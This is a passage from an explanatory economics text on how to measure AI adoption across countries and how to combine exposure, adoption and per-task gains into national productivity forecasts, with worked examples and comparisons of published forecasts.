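An effect measured among AI users in one country matters little in another where hardly anyone uses AI, so a forecaster has to find out how much her own country uses it. Published figures vary widely even for the United States. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. In a survey from about the same time, 43 percent of American workers said they used it for their jobs. Estimates from surveys of American firms range from 7 to 78 percent.

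Most of the disagreement comes from what each source counts.

| Source | What it counts | Whom it misses or guesses at |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, estimated from Windows computers | People who use AI only on a phone |
| Anthropic | A country's share of Claude conversations, divided by its share of working-age people | Users of every other chatbot |
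| World Bank | Internet users who use ChatGPT, estimated from web traffic | Users of other chatbots |
| Worker surveys | Workers who say they use AI for their jobs | Workers who don't notice the AI inside other software |
| Firm surveys | Firms that report using AI | Staff who use it without telling the firm |

Microsoft's series covers 147 economies. Microsoft estimated that 17.8 percent of working-age people worldwide used AI in the first quarter of 2026, with 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South. By the second quarter these figures had risen to 18.8, 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September edition.

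Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it did widen, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. A forecaster who extends the trend in points will predict a widening gap, while one who extends the ratio will predict that use keeps growing at the same pace in both groups.

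### How Microsoft gets from Windows computers to whole countries

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of people in each country who use AI. It starts with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, counting only users who share diagnostic data and are active for at least 90 minutes a month. It multiplies this share by a factor for how common computers and tablets are, which runs from 0.1 in the country where they are rarest to about 1 in the countries where they are most common. To add phone users, it assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers as web traffic does. It then subtracts an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

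Two countries where the same share of Windows users use AI can have very different estimates. Suppose the share is 20 percent in both. Country A has a device factor of 1 and equal traffic from phones and computers, so its estimate is 20 percent on computers plus 20 percent on phones, minus a 4 percent overlap, or 36 percent. Country B has a device factor of 0.19 and three times as much traffic from phones as from computers, so its estimate is 3.8 plus 11.4 minus 0.4, or about 15 percent.

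### Does the adjustment create the link with income?

Counting devices is right for measuring how many people use AI, because people without a device can't use it. But richer countries have more devices, which accounts for part of any correlation between income and Microsoft's figure. The rank correlation of 0.83 that Misra and colleagues report between AI use and GDP per person therefore does not show that people in richer countries are keener to use AI once they have access to it.

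Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing each group's rate of AI use by its internet access gives a rate among people online of about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. The North's rate is then 30 percent higher than the South's, rather than 79 percent higher, so internet access accounts for a large part of the gap but not all of it.

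Sources that make no device adjustment also find a strong link between AI use and income. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It gives each country an index, which is its share of conversations divided by its share of the working-age population that Anthropic counts. The United States has 21.6 percent of the conversations and about 6 percent of that population, so its index is 3.62. India's is 0.27. Across countries, 1 percent more GDP per person goes with about 0.7 percent more use per person, so a country with a tenth of another's GDP per person has about a fifth of its use per person.

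This index counts conversations, so it reflects both how many people use Claude and how often they use it. It also reflects how well known Claude is in each country. But use rises with income even among American states, where 1 percent more GDP per person goes with 1.8 percent more use. Income explains less than half of the variation between states, but differences in their internet access are too small to produce such a steep increase.

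The World Bank's figures also show a gap among people who are online. In April 2025, the share of internet users on ChatGPT was about 36 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, a far larger gap than any in Microsoft's data. Part of the difference between the two sources comes from how they group countries, since the Global South includes many middle-income countries and low-income countries are a small part of it. The World Bank's figure also covers only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China.

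Microsoft's method probably also overstates AI use in the poorest countries. Misra and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for the device factor because estimates for these countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. Countries with little data get a regional average, so Ethiopia, Somalia and Tanzania share one East African figure, and Tanzania's number partly reflects AI use in neighbouring countries.

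For forecasting, it is safer to separate the share of people who are online from the share of those people who use AI. Otherwise, a forecaster may use internet access to predict a figure that already includes a very similar measure.

### Where the rankings disagree

Rich countries have plenty of devices, but the sources disagree about them too.

| Country | Microsoft, first half of 2025 | Claude index, August 2025 | Workers using AI for their jobs, early 2026 |
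|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40.9% | 1.94 | Among the lowest three of seven countries |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 2.67 | 36% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 1.84 | Among the lowest three of seven countries |
| United States | 26.3% | 3.62 | 43% |

France is far ahead of the United States in Microsoft's data and far behind it in the other two sources. The last column comes from a survey of workers in the United States and six European countries in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Private use can't explain why the sources disagree, because Americans in that survey also used AI outside work more than people in any of the European countries did.

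Most Windows users in parts of Europe refuse to share their data, so Microsoft has little data from those countries and adjusts their figures towards the world average. This would lower France's figure, so it can't explain why the figure is so high. Another possible explanation is that many American AI users have Apple computers, which Windows records don't cover. Misra and colleagues correct for the number of Apple computers but have to assume that their owners use AI as much as Windows users do.

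The worker survey is more trustworthy for comparing rich countries. Bick and colleagues asked the same question everywhere and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce, and their American results on jobs, hours and earnings agree with government data. But they used an online panel, which may attract people who are comfortable with technology. Their estimate for Italy is 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the European Union's official household survey, although the official figure also looks low compared with another Italian survey. Microsoft's series is better for following one country over time, since most of its errors stay the same from one quarter to the next.

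### Four answers about American firms

Firm surveys disagree even more, and Bick and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the wording of the questions.

| What the survey asked | Share of American firms |
|---|---|
| Did you use AI in producing goods or services? (early 2025) | 7% |
| Did you use AI in any business function? (November 2025) | 17% |
| Do you use any of these AI technologies? (projected from European answers, 2025) | 34% |
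| The same kind of question, put to senior executives | 78% |

The US Census Bureau asked the first two questions. An accounting firm that used a chatbot only for its advertising could truthfully have answered no to the first. The 34 percent is an estimate of how American firms would have answered the European Union's survey, which lists technologies from speech recognition to self-driving vehicles. A list reminds people of things they might not otherwise call AI.

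The 78 percent figure is weighted by number of employees, and the unweighted figure is 69 percent. Large firms also appear to be overrepresented, since about 30 percent of the firms in that sample have at least 100 employees, compared with about 2 percent of American firms. The executives had also just answered questions about their own use of AI, which may have influenced their answers about their firms.

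Surveys give different levels of AI use, but their rankings of countries are more dependable. In 33 countries covered by European surveys, the correlation between the share of workers and the share of firms using AI is 0.73. A forecaster can therefore use one survey to rank countries, but figures from different surveys aren't comparable. A German official who compared the 26 percent of German firms in the European survey with the 78 percent from a survey of American executives would think Germany was much further behind than it is. When executives in Germany answered the same survey as the Americans, the figure was 65 percent.

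### Why Europe trails the United States

The United States still leads Europe when surveys ask the same questions in both places, but by a smaller margin. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 4 percent in the European Union. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used AI, compared with a European average of 32 percent, with national rates ranging from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in the United Kingdom.

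The gap in intensity of use is wider. Americans spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by 1.1 points or less in the three lowest countries.

The gap between European countries in the share of firms using AI is also widening. Across Europe, the share using any AI technology rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, and most of the countries that started ahead increased their lead. More than 35 percent of firms use AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but fewer than 10 percent do in Greece, Poland and Romania.

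Price can't explain the gap, since a ChatGPT subscription costs about the same in Europe and the United States and basic versions are free. Bick and colleagues estimated how much of the gap would remain if European countries had the same mix of workers and firms as the United States. Differences in the mix accounted for 6.1 percentage points of the average 10.9-point gap among employees. Occupation, industry and firm size accounted for about twice as much as age, education and sex.

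Sweden's gap disappeared entirely after this adjustment. Britain's grew, because its mix of jobs and firms already favours AI.

Management seems to account for much of the rest, as it did with computers in the 1990s. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. Higher-scoring employers also more often encouraged staff to use AI and paid for the tools. Once the economists added encouragement to the calculation, it accounted for nearly all of the gap between the United States and Europe.

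This does not prove that encouragement would close the gap, because managers may encourage AI where staff already find it useful, and keen users may be more likely to remember being encouraged. Training, which would be the easiest for a government to subsidise, did not predict use.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI for their jobs, with national rates from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. People in occupations highly exposed to AI used it more. This link was stronger among workers who had degrees, did abstract tasks or had a say in how their workplace runs. It was also stronger in countries where more people regularly use computers at work and where employers provide more training.

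Two countries with the same share of clerks and accountants can differ greatly in how many of those workers use AI. Training looks more helpful in Henseke's data than in the survey by Bick and colleagues, probably because the two measured different things. A country where workers train regularly may be better at adopting any new tool, even if an AI course on its own does little.

### How firms can look similar when people don't

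In a 2026 World Bank survey of firms in seven countries, Davies and colleagues found that AI adoption in developing countries was close to the American rate. That seems to contradict the very wide gaps between countries in individual use.

Both can be true because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee uses AI. The World Bank's enterprise surveys also normally cover only registered firms with at least five employees, while most people in poorer countries work on small farms, for themselves or in unregistered businesses.

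Two countries can look the same in a survey of registered firms even if the share of workers using AI is 15 times higher in one than in the other. Suppose 40 percent of registered firms use AI in each country. In the richer one, half the staff of those firms use it and registered firms employ 90 percent of all workers, so the share of workers using AI is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 18 percent. In the poorer one, 15 percent of the staff use it and registered firms employ 20 percent of workers, so the share is 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 1.2 percent.

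What counts as "close to the American rate" also depends on which American rate is used, since the four answers are so far apart. A finance ministry should treat the firm figure as evidence that registered firms in developing countries can get AI and have reasons to try it. To forecast output, it also needs to know how many employees use AI and those firms' share of the economy.

### What AI-using firms already had

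Firms that use AI are usually well equipped before they start. The study of 15 OECD countries described earlier found that advanced digital tools tend to build on simpler ones. In Britain in 2023, AI use was also more common among well-managed firms, at 20 percent in the top tenth for management quality and 2 percent in the bottom tenth.

AI's effect on productivity is easy to overrate when firms that were already more productive are more likely to use it. Suppose AI has no effect, and 50 of 100 firms have good software and skilled staff and produce 120 units per worker, while the other 50 produce 100. If 30 of the well-equipped firms and five of the others use AI, users will average 117 units per worker and non-users 106. This premium of about 10 percent comes entirely from what the firms already had, and comparing firms with similar software and staff removes it.

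In *A Portrait of AI Adopters across Countries* (2023), which covers 11 countries, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli of the OECD found that firms using AI were more productive than other firms, especially among the largest. Their advantage seemed to depend heavily on computing skills, fast connections and other digital technologies. A forecaster who multiplied this raw productivity premium by the number of firms expected to adopt AI would count the value of those skills and technologies as a gain from AI.

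### Students, programmers and everyone else

Two countries with the same share of users may use AI for different things. In Appel and colleagues' data, programming accounts for more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. In countries with higher use per person, Claude use extends further into education, science and office work.

Users in low-use countries were also more likely than those in high-use countries to hand Claude a whole task instead of working through it step by step. This held after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of tasks people brought. They suggest that the first people to adopt AI in any country may prefer to delegate.

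In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled up to 250 regular users of Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in each of 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. They used a language model to sort nearly 690,000 conversations by purpose. In two-thirds of the countries, most users mainly wanted help with schoolwork. Schoolwork was more common in poorer countries and leisure in richer ones.

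Neither source alone is enough to measure a country's AI use, because different chatbots attract different kinds of users. Programmers favour Claude, and students without much money may favour a free product that comes with Windows. Daepp and Slaughter also note that students may be the first people to adopt AI in any country, in which case AI use in poorer countries would look more like use in richer ones as it spreads.

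The difference affects when any economic gain appears. If a programmer in Bangalore finishes a client's project faster, the result can appear in this year's output. Homework help can raise output only years later, and only if the student learns more than she would have without it.

### Language

A chatbot that works poorly in somebody's language is less useful to them, even if it is free and they have a good phone. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with how well 15 models scored in it on a standard test. Most languages with an average score below about 65 were used less than a hundredth as much as English, and use was higher above that score. The average score was 64.6 for European and American languages, 58.1 for Asian and Pacific ones, and 41.3 for African ones. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote to the chatbot in English was larger than the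 share of people who speak it.

AI models perform poorly in languages with little text online, but that may not be the only reason speakers of these languages use AI less. They often also have less schooling and poorer internet connections. Even so, research that Daepp and Slaughter cite found that adoption in countries where these languages predominate is about 20 percent lower than demographics, income and internet access would predict.

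Adoption can also speed up when AI models get better at a country's language. Microsoft credits such improvements with part of the recent surge in Asia. In South Korea, use rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. GPT-5 was much better in Korean than earlier models, and ChatGPT use in the country jumped after GPT-5's release in August 2025. In Japanese, GPT-5 scored 87 percent on one demanding test, slightly above its score in English.

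Language also doesn't fully explain the gap between Japan and the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly a year after a leading model had caught up in Japanese, Japan's rate of AI use was still only 24.7 percent, compared with 33 percent in the United States. When models improve in Swahili or Yoruba, a reasonable forecast for speakers of those languages is an increase between Japan's and South Korea's, and smaller than either where few people are online.

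### Countries above the level their income predicts

Forecasters look for countries that use more AI than their income predicts, because these may have found something others can copy. The Anthropic index gives a simple way to check:

expected index = American index × (country's income ÷ American income)^0.7

Brazil's income per person is about an eighth of America's at market exchange rates, so its expected index is 3.62 × (1/8)^0.7, or roughly 0.84. Its actual index is at least 0.89, the bottom of the group where Appel and colleagues place it. Argentina is richer than Brazil but falls in the group below.

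Brazil therefore uses Claude slightly more than expected, but the margin is too small to base a forecast on. Brazilians differ more clearly in what they use Claude for, asking for legal help and translation more than users elsewhere. Appel and colleagues link the legal requests to Brazil's early use of AI in its courts. If they are right, a public institution has influenced what people use AI for, though not necessarily how much they use it.

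The exceptions are larger in Microsoft's data. Jordan and Costa Rica, at about 25 percent in the first half of 2025, nearly matched the United States. South Africa reached 23.1 percent in early 2026, according to IT-Online, well above the average for the Global South. Singapore's rate of 58.6 percent in the first half of 2025 was more than double the American rate, and Singapore was also ahead in Claude use.

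Singapore's lead is the most convincing of these because two unrelated sources show it. Jordan's figure needs more checking because Microsoft's method assumes that people with only a phone use AI at about the same rate as computer owners. In a country where fewer people own computers, those who do are likely to be richer and better educated than those who don't. A survey of a few thousand Jordanians would show whether the whole country is ahead or only its Windows users.

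## Building a country-by-country forecast

A forecaster who knows how much her country uses AI can combine that figure with the country's exposure to AI and the gain per task to estimate the effect on productivity. Many published forecasts use this calculation and disagree mainly because economists put different numbers into it.

### Deriving the calculation

An economy's total cost is the sum of what it spends on each task. If one task accounts for 2 percent of the total and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the same output costs 0.2 percent less. Adding this up gives the saving for the whole economy:

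saving = sum over tasks of (task's share of total cost × fall in that task's cost)

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this version of Hulten's theorem for his American forecast. Tasks that AI can't do, and tasks for which nobody uses it, add nothing to the sum. If the gain is about the same on all the others, the sum becomes:

productivity gain = exposure × adoption × average gain per task

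Exposure should be measured as a share of output, not of jobs. Adoption should be the share of exposed work that people do with AI, which is much smaller than the share of people who have tried a chatbot. The gain should be the extra output from the same labour and capital, but many trials report time saved instead. A programmer who finishes a job in 56 percent less time can do 127 percent more in a day, so a forecaster can't average the 56 percent time saving with a 15 percent rise in output from another trial.

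The formula also assumes that AI works as well in her country as it did in the trials. If it doesn't, she can multiply by a fourth factor for missing complements, usually between 0 and 1. It would be 0.5 if weak management halved the gain among users. It could be negative for some users, since struggling business owners in Kenya did worse with AI. The factor should exclude anything that stops people from using AI at all, such as the lack of a phone, because the adoption figure already reflects that.

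### Why it holds only for small changes

The formula holds each task's share of costs fixed, which is a good approximation when AI makes tasks a little cheaper but a bad one when it makes them almost free.

Suppose people use AI for tasks that make up 21 percent of a country's costs. The table shows how much output rises if those tasks become 30 percent more productive or ten times as productive. The increase depends on how easily firms and customers can replace other work with the work AI has made cheaper.

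| How tasks combine | 30% more productive | Ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| The economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions | 5.1% | 23% |
| Each task keeps its share of spending | 5.7% | 62% |
| Spending moves strongly towards cheaper tasks (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 6.3% | 189% |

The formula gives 6.3 and 189 percent, the same as the last row. The 6.3 percent figure is at most 1.2 points too high, a small error compared with the other uncertainties, but the 189 percent figure could be eight times too high. If the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a house needs both plans and bricks, even free AI would raise output by only 27 percent, because people would still have to do the other 79 percent of the work.

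### Two invented countries

Country A is rich and has many office workers, while country B is poorer and has more farmers and shopkeepers. The table shows each country's gain over ten years, and how B's gain changes when one of its figures is replaced with A's.

| | Exposure | Adoption | Gain per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6.3% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.1% |
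| B with A's exposure | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.6% |
| B with A's adoption | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.7% |

Exposure and adoption contribute almost equally to the gap, since A's exposure is 2.3 times B's and its adoption is 2.4 times B's. Raising either one to A's level in B would close only about 30 percent of the gap. Raising both would close all of it, because higher adoption has a larger effect in a country where AI can do more of the work.

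In real data, adoption seems to matter more than exposure. The World Bank attributes two-thirds of the difference in gains between high-income and developing countries to adoption and one-third to exposure. Adoption is also easier to change, since raising exposure means changing what a country produces.

Assuming the same gain per task in both countries is a reasonable starting point. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), an OECD study of poorer countries, reviewed the evidence and found no clear difference in this gain between countries at different income levels. Less skilled workers often gain more from AI than more skilled workers in the same occupation, but in a representative sample of British workers, people with more and less education gained about the same on basic tasks. If missing complements halved B's gain per task, its total gain would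 fall to 0.6 percent, less than a tenth of A's.

### Adding ranges

Suppose the forecaster is 95 percent sure that each input lies within the range shown below. The gain per task has the same wide range in both countries, but adoption is harder to estimate in B than in A.

| | Exposure | Adoption | Gain per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 2.9% to 13.9% |
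| B | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.10 to 0.63 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.3% to 3.8% |

Multiplying B's three lowest values together, and then its three highest, would give a range of 0.15 to 8.4 percent. That is too wide, because all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can combine them like this:

(log of the result's factor)² = sum over inputs of (log of the input's factor)²

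An input's factor is how many times too high or too low the input could be. For B, the factors are 1.5 for exposure, 2.5 for adoption and 2 for the gain, which combine to about 3.4. Dividing and multiplying the result of 1.1 percent by 3.4 gives a range of about 0.3 to 3.7 percent.

More than half of the uncertainty in B's forecast comes from adoption, so its ministry would learn most from a good survey of how workers use AI. About three-quarters of the uncertainty in A's forecast comes from the gain per task, so A would learn more from trials inside its own firms.

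The two countries' ranges overlap, but most of the error in the gain per task is common to both. If AI turns out to be less useful than the trials suggest, it will be less useful everywhere. Without that shared error, A's gain is between 1.9 and 16 times B's. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident about which country will gain more, even when they are unsure how much each will gain.

These ranges cover only errors in the inputs. Countries also differ in ways the formula omits, so a prediction interval based on past technologies would usually be wider.

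### How published forecasts fill in the numbers

Acemoglu assumed that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy, and that firms would find it worth using for 23 percent of those within ten years. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI from chatbots. He converted a 27 percent saving in labour costs into a 14.4 percent saving in total costs, because labour is only about half the cost of these tasks. Multiplying 20, 23 and 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

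*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) covers the members of the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. In its central scenario, between 30 and 60 percent of tasks are exposed, depending on the country. Adoption follows the path of computers and the internet, which reached 40 percent of American firms in ten years, and the gain per task is 30 percent. For a leading country with half its tasks exposed, the total gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percent. That is nine times Acemoglu's figure, although no input is more than 2.5 times his.

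Much of the disagreement is about whether AI saves capital as well as labour. Filippucci and colleagues apply the full 30 percent to total factor productivity, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. This is plausible over ten years, since firms can rent smaller offices. But their model leaves out the cost of producing AI, and a firm that saves on desks may spend some of the money on computing. The right figure is probably between 14 and 30 percent.

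Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) replaced adoption with two measures in *The Global Impact of AI*. Preparedness is an index of each country's digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access measures whether a country can get the chips, data and partnerships that AI needs. The economists multiplied these by exposure to set each country's productivity gain, then used the gains in a model of the world economy.

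| Forecast | Exposure | Adoption | Gain per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 20% of tasks | 23% of exposed tasks | 14.4% of total cost | Total factor productivity up 0.66% in ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD and G20 | 30% to 60% of tasks | About 40% of firms in leading countries | 30% | Real income per person in the OECD up 0.1 to 0.95 points a year |
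| Cerutti and colleagues, world | High-exposure jobs, up to 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones | Preparedness and access | Low and high scenarios | World GDP up 1.3% or nearly 4% in ten years |
| Chaar and colleagues, poorer countries | About half the rich-country share in low-income countries | Limited by schooling, power and price | No clear difference by income | Low exposure alone cuts the gain by 40% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income ones |
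| World Bank, 52 countries | Estimated by country | Current rates | Six earlier studies | Gain in advanced economies more than double that in developing ones |

The results are in different units, so to compare them for the United States, a forecaster can convert each one to a rise in GDP over ten years. Filippucci and colleagues multiply productivity gains by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment they attract, and doing the same to Acemoglu's figure gives about 1 percent. The IMF economists project 1.9 or 5.6 percent. The OECD scenarios give roughly 4 to 13 percent.

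The World Bank also estimates potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, for the 2020s. Under its most optimistic assumptions, advanced economies would grow by 3.6 percent a year instead of 1.2, and developing ones by 4.9 percent instead of 4.1, so the gain would be three times as large in the richer group. Under its least optimistic assumptions, advanced economies would grow by 1.3 percent a year.

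### Why the gap between countries depends on the adoption measure

The forecasts also differ on how unequal the gains will be. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. In a scenario with limited access to AI, the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries, and better preparedness narrows the gap but does not close it. Filippucci and colleagues find much larger differences. Across the scenarios, Mexico and Colombia gain about 0.03 to 0.2 percentage points a year, while the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg gain 0.4 to 1.2.

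The IMF's preparedness index probably makes poor countries look closer to rich ones than they are. It averages four categories with equal weight, so a country that scored 0.6 on three and zero on digital infrastructure would still score 0.45, although hardly anybody there could go online. Chaar and colleagues point out that ChatGPT use in low-income countries is about a tenth of the rich-country rate, a much larger gap than in the IMF's estimates.

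They also give figures for the obstacles that keep people from using AI altogether. In low-income countries, only 47 percent of people have electricity, and 59 percent have no formal schooling. Almost no chatbot users anywhere lack formal schooling, so unless AI becomes easy to use by voice, adoption in these countries is unlikely to go much above the remaining 41 percent, even if the average index suggests more. The OECD economists roughly calculate that these countries' younger workforces raise adoption by 5 to 10 percent, which would take B from 0.25 to at most 0.275.

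Exposure figures borrowed from another country can be misleading in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, combines American data on each industry's exposure with the IMF index for 56 economies. This is practical where local data are missing, but an industry's exposure varies between countries. Exposure in construction, for instance, ranges from about 10 to 20 percent across the OECD and G20, because building firms in some countries employ more managers and clerks.

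### Where past technologies enter

Past technologies affect these forecasts mostly through the assumed level of AI adoption. Filippucci and colleagues base their slow, medium and fast scenarios on how widely three earlier technologies were used in the United States ten years after each became easy to use. Electricity had reached 23 percent of firms, computers and the internet 40 percent, and mobile phones 60 percent of individuals. They expect adoption to follow an S-shaped curve in every country, with late adopters starting at an earlier point on it.

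On a logistic curve, the odds of using the technology (users divided by non-users) grow at a constant rate. Suppose they rise tenfold in ten years and every firm eventually adopts. A country that starts with 6 percent of firms using AI will reach 39 percent after ten years, and one that starts with 1 percent will reach 9 percent. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 30, although both countries follow the same curve.

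The forecast therefore depends heavily on today's adoption figure, which is often a guess. For countries without comparable surveys, the OECD economists predicted it from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. They estimated that 0.04 percent of Indian firms used AI intensively in their core business. Other surveys suggested that Indian firms used AI about 50 percent more than American ones, which would put the figure at 9.3 percent. On the invented curve above, India would reach 0.4 percent from the lower starting point and 51 percent from the higher one. The economists calculated both cases but mostly discuss the higher one.

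The shared curve may also overestimate long-run adoption in countries that adopt late, since with past technologies they tended to level off below the leaders. The starting point matters more in a ten-year forecast, but longer forecasts should use a lower ceiling for countries with weak complements.

We can also check the forecast against past technologies. Computers and related technologies added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. The OECD's central estimate of AI's contribution in the leading countries is just below that range. An early Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 points a year for the United States would require AI to match the effect of computers in their best decade.

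### Gains and losses through trade

The formula counts only AI used within the country, but a country that uses little AI can still gain when its suppliers use it and lower their prices. It can also lose when its competitors use AI and lower theirs.

Suppose country B's imports and exports each equal 30 percent of its GDP, and AI abroad makes its imports 3 percent cheaper. B saves 0.9 percent of GDP. If it exports cocoa and the price falls by 0.5 percent, it loses 0.15 percent of GDP, so trade adds about 0.75 percent to its own gain of 1.1 percent. If it sells call-centre work instead, and rivals using AI push the price down by 6 percent, it loses 1.8 percent and its total gain is 0.2 percent.

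Filippucci and colleagues estimated these effects with a model of 76 economies, each with 45 industries. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe and even more in parts of Latin America, partly because the gains from AI at home are so small in these regions.

The economists then asked what would happen if one country used no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country would gain only about 0.03 points of income growth a year, or 0.3 percent over a decade. It would still get cheaper imports, but lost export earnings would cancel most of the benefit. Britain, which exports a lot of finance, and Israel, which exports software services, would each lose about 0.2 points a year from weaker competitiveness, around a quarter of their gain in the central scenario. Norway and Australia are also vulnerable because buyers can easily replace one country's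 oil or ore with another's.

Trade might also help firms learn to use AI. If this effect is as strong as the one economists have measured for patents, it makes little difference to countries' gains. In a second version, with an effect about six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples, and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40 to 90 percent. The economists chose that strength so that adoption in Latin America would grow as fast as in the slowest EU countries. The second version therefore estimates the benefit of faster adoption, but it isn't evidence that trade will speed adoption up.

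The model understates the risk for countries that sell office work abroad. It assumes that the share of people with jobs stays the same, so a call-centre worker who loses her job finds another one. The Philippines has about 1.3 million people in business process outsourcing, including call centres, and many of them would struggle to find equally good jobs. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign firms will bring such work home. According to the World Bank, some studies of how AI affects the outsourcing of services have so far found gains, some losses and some no measurable change. A forecaster should therefore give this effect a range that includes both gains and losses.

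Some countries will gain from making the equipment AI runs on. Goods that AI depends on, such as chips and electronics, made up about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 and almost 17 percent by late 2025, according to the World Bank. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Exposure × adoption × gain leaves out this income, so a forecaster for Malaysia or Vietnam has to add it separately.

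### If AI reaches manual tasks

In the World Bank's scenario where AI reaches manual work, more than half of employment in developing countries becomes exposed by 2035, which seems to imply a much larger gain for them.

Suppose AI-driven machines raise A's exposure from 0.35 to 0.65 and B's from 0.15 to 0.50. If adoption stays the same, A's gain rises to 11.7 percent and B's to 3.8 percent, more than three times its earlier figure. But this applies the adoption rate of chatbots to machines, which cost far more and compete with low-paid workers. It is safer to calculate the two kinds of AI separately. If A uses machines for 20 percent of the newly exposed work and B for 5 percent:

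A: 6.3% + (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30) = 8.1%

B: 1.1% + (0.35 × 0.05 × 0.30) = 1.7%

B's gain is still only about a fifth of A's.

Developing countries' exposure can also rise because people change jobs. If these countries shifted towards office work at the pace needed to match today's rich countries within 40 years, the exposed share of employment in 2035 would be just over 30 percent, instead of 25 percent, in the World Bank's moderate scenario. AI might slow that shift by taking over some of the jobs that people would have moved into.

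### If 2026 models are used to measure exposure

The most common measure of exposure comes from judgements about what language models could do in 2023. A task counts as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Filippucci and colleagues found that the exposed share of tasks ranges from 20 percent in India to 40 percent in Luxembourg with the language model alone, and from just over 30 percent to 60 percent with software built around the model.

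The second version was meant to anticipate better models, but even its judgements are three years old, and agents can now finish projects that were out of reach in 2023. If a new assessment raised A's exposure to 0.55 and B's to 0.25, their gains would rise to 9.9 and 1.9 percent. The gap between them would widen from 5.2 to 8 points, but the ratio would hardly change. Improvements in AI therefore affect a forecast of how much each country gains more than a forecast of how countries rank.

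The forecaster would also need new figures for the gain per task. Many of the trials behind the 30 percent used models from 2022 and 2023. Newer models may save more time on the same tasks, but the tasks they have only recently become able to do may be harder, so people may spend longer checking the results. Combining 2026 exposure with 2023 gains would mix two generations of AI. And if agents become able to do whole tasks at a tenth of the cost, the gain will be too large for the simple formula.

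### What forecasts of much larger gains assume

The formula estimates a one-off rise in the level of productivity. Some growth models produce far larger effects because they assume that AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu leaves out AI's most important effects, such as a possible doubling of productivity growth if more research came to rely on computing power.

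Suppose AI raises annual productivity growth from 1 percent to 2 percent. Productivity would then be 10 percent higher than it would have been without AI after ten years, and 34 percent higher after thirty, while A's one-off gain would still be 6.3 percent. AI is already speeding up parts of scientific work, such as generating and testing hypotheses, but faster research raises productivity only once firms turn the results into products and people adopt them.

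Models with even faster growth assume that AI can do nearly all work. If an economy needs tasks in fixed proportions and AI does some of them for nothing, output can rise to at most:

1 ÷ (share of work that AI can't do)

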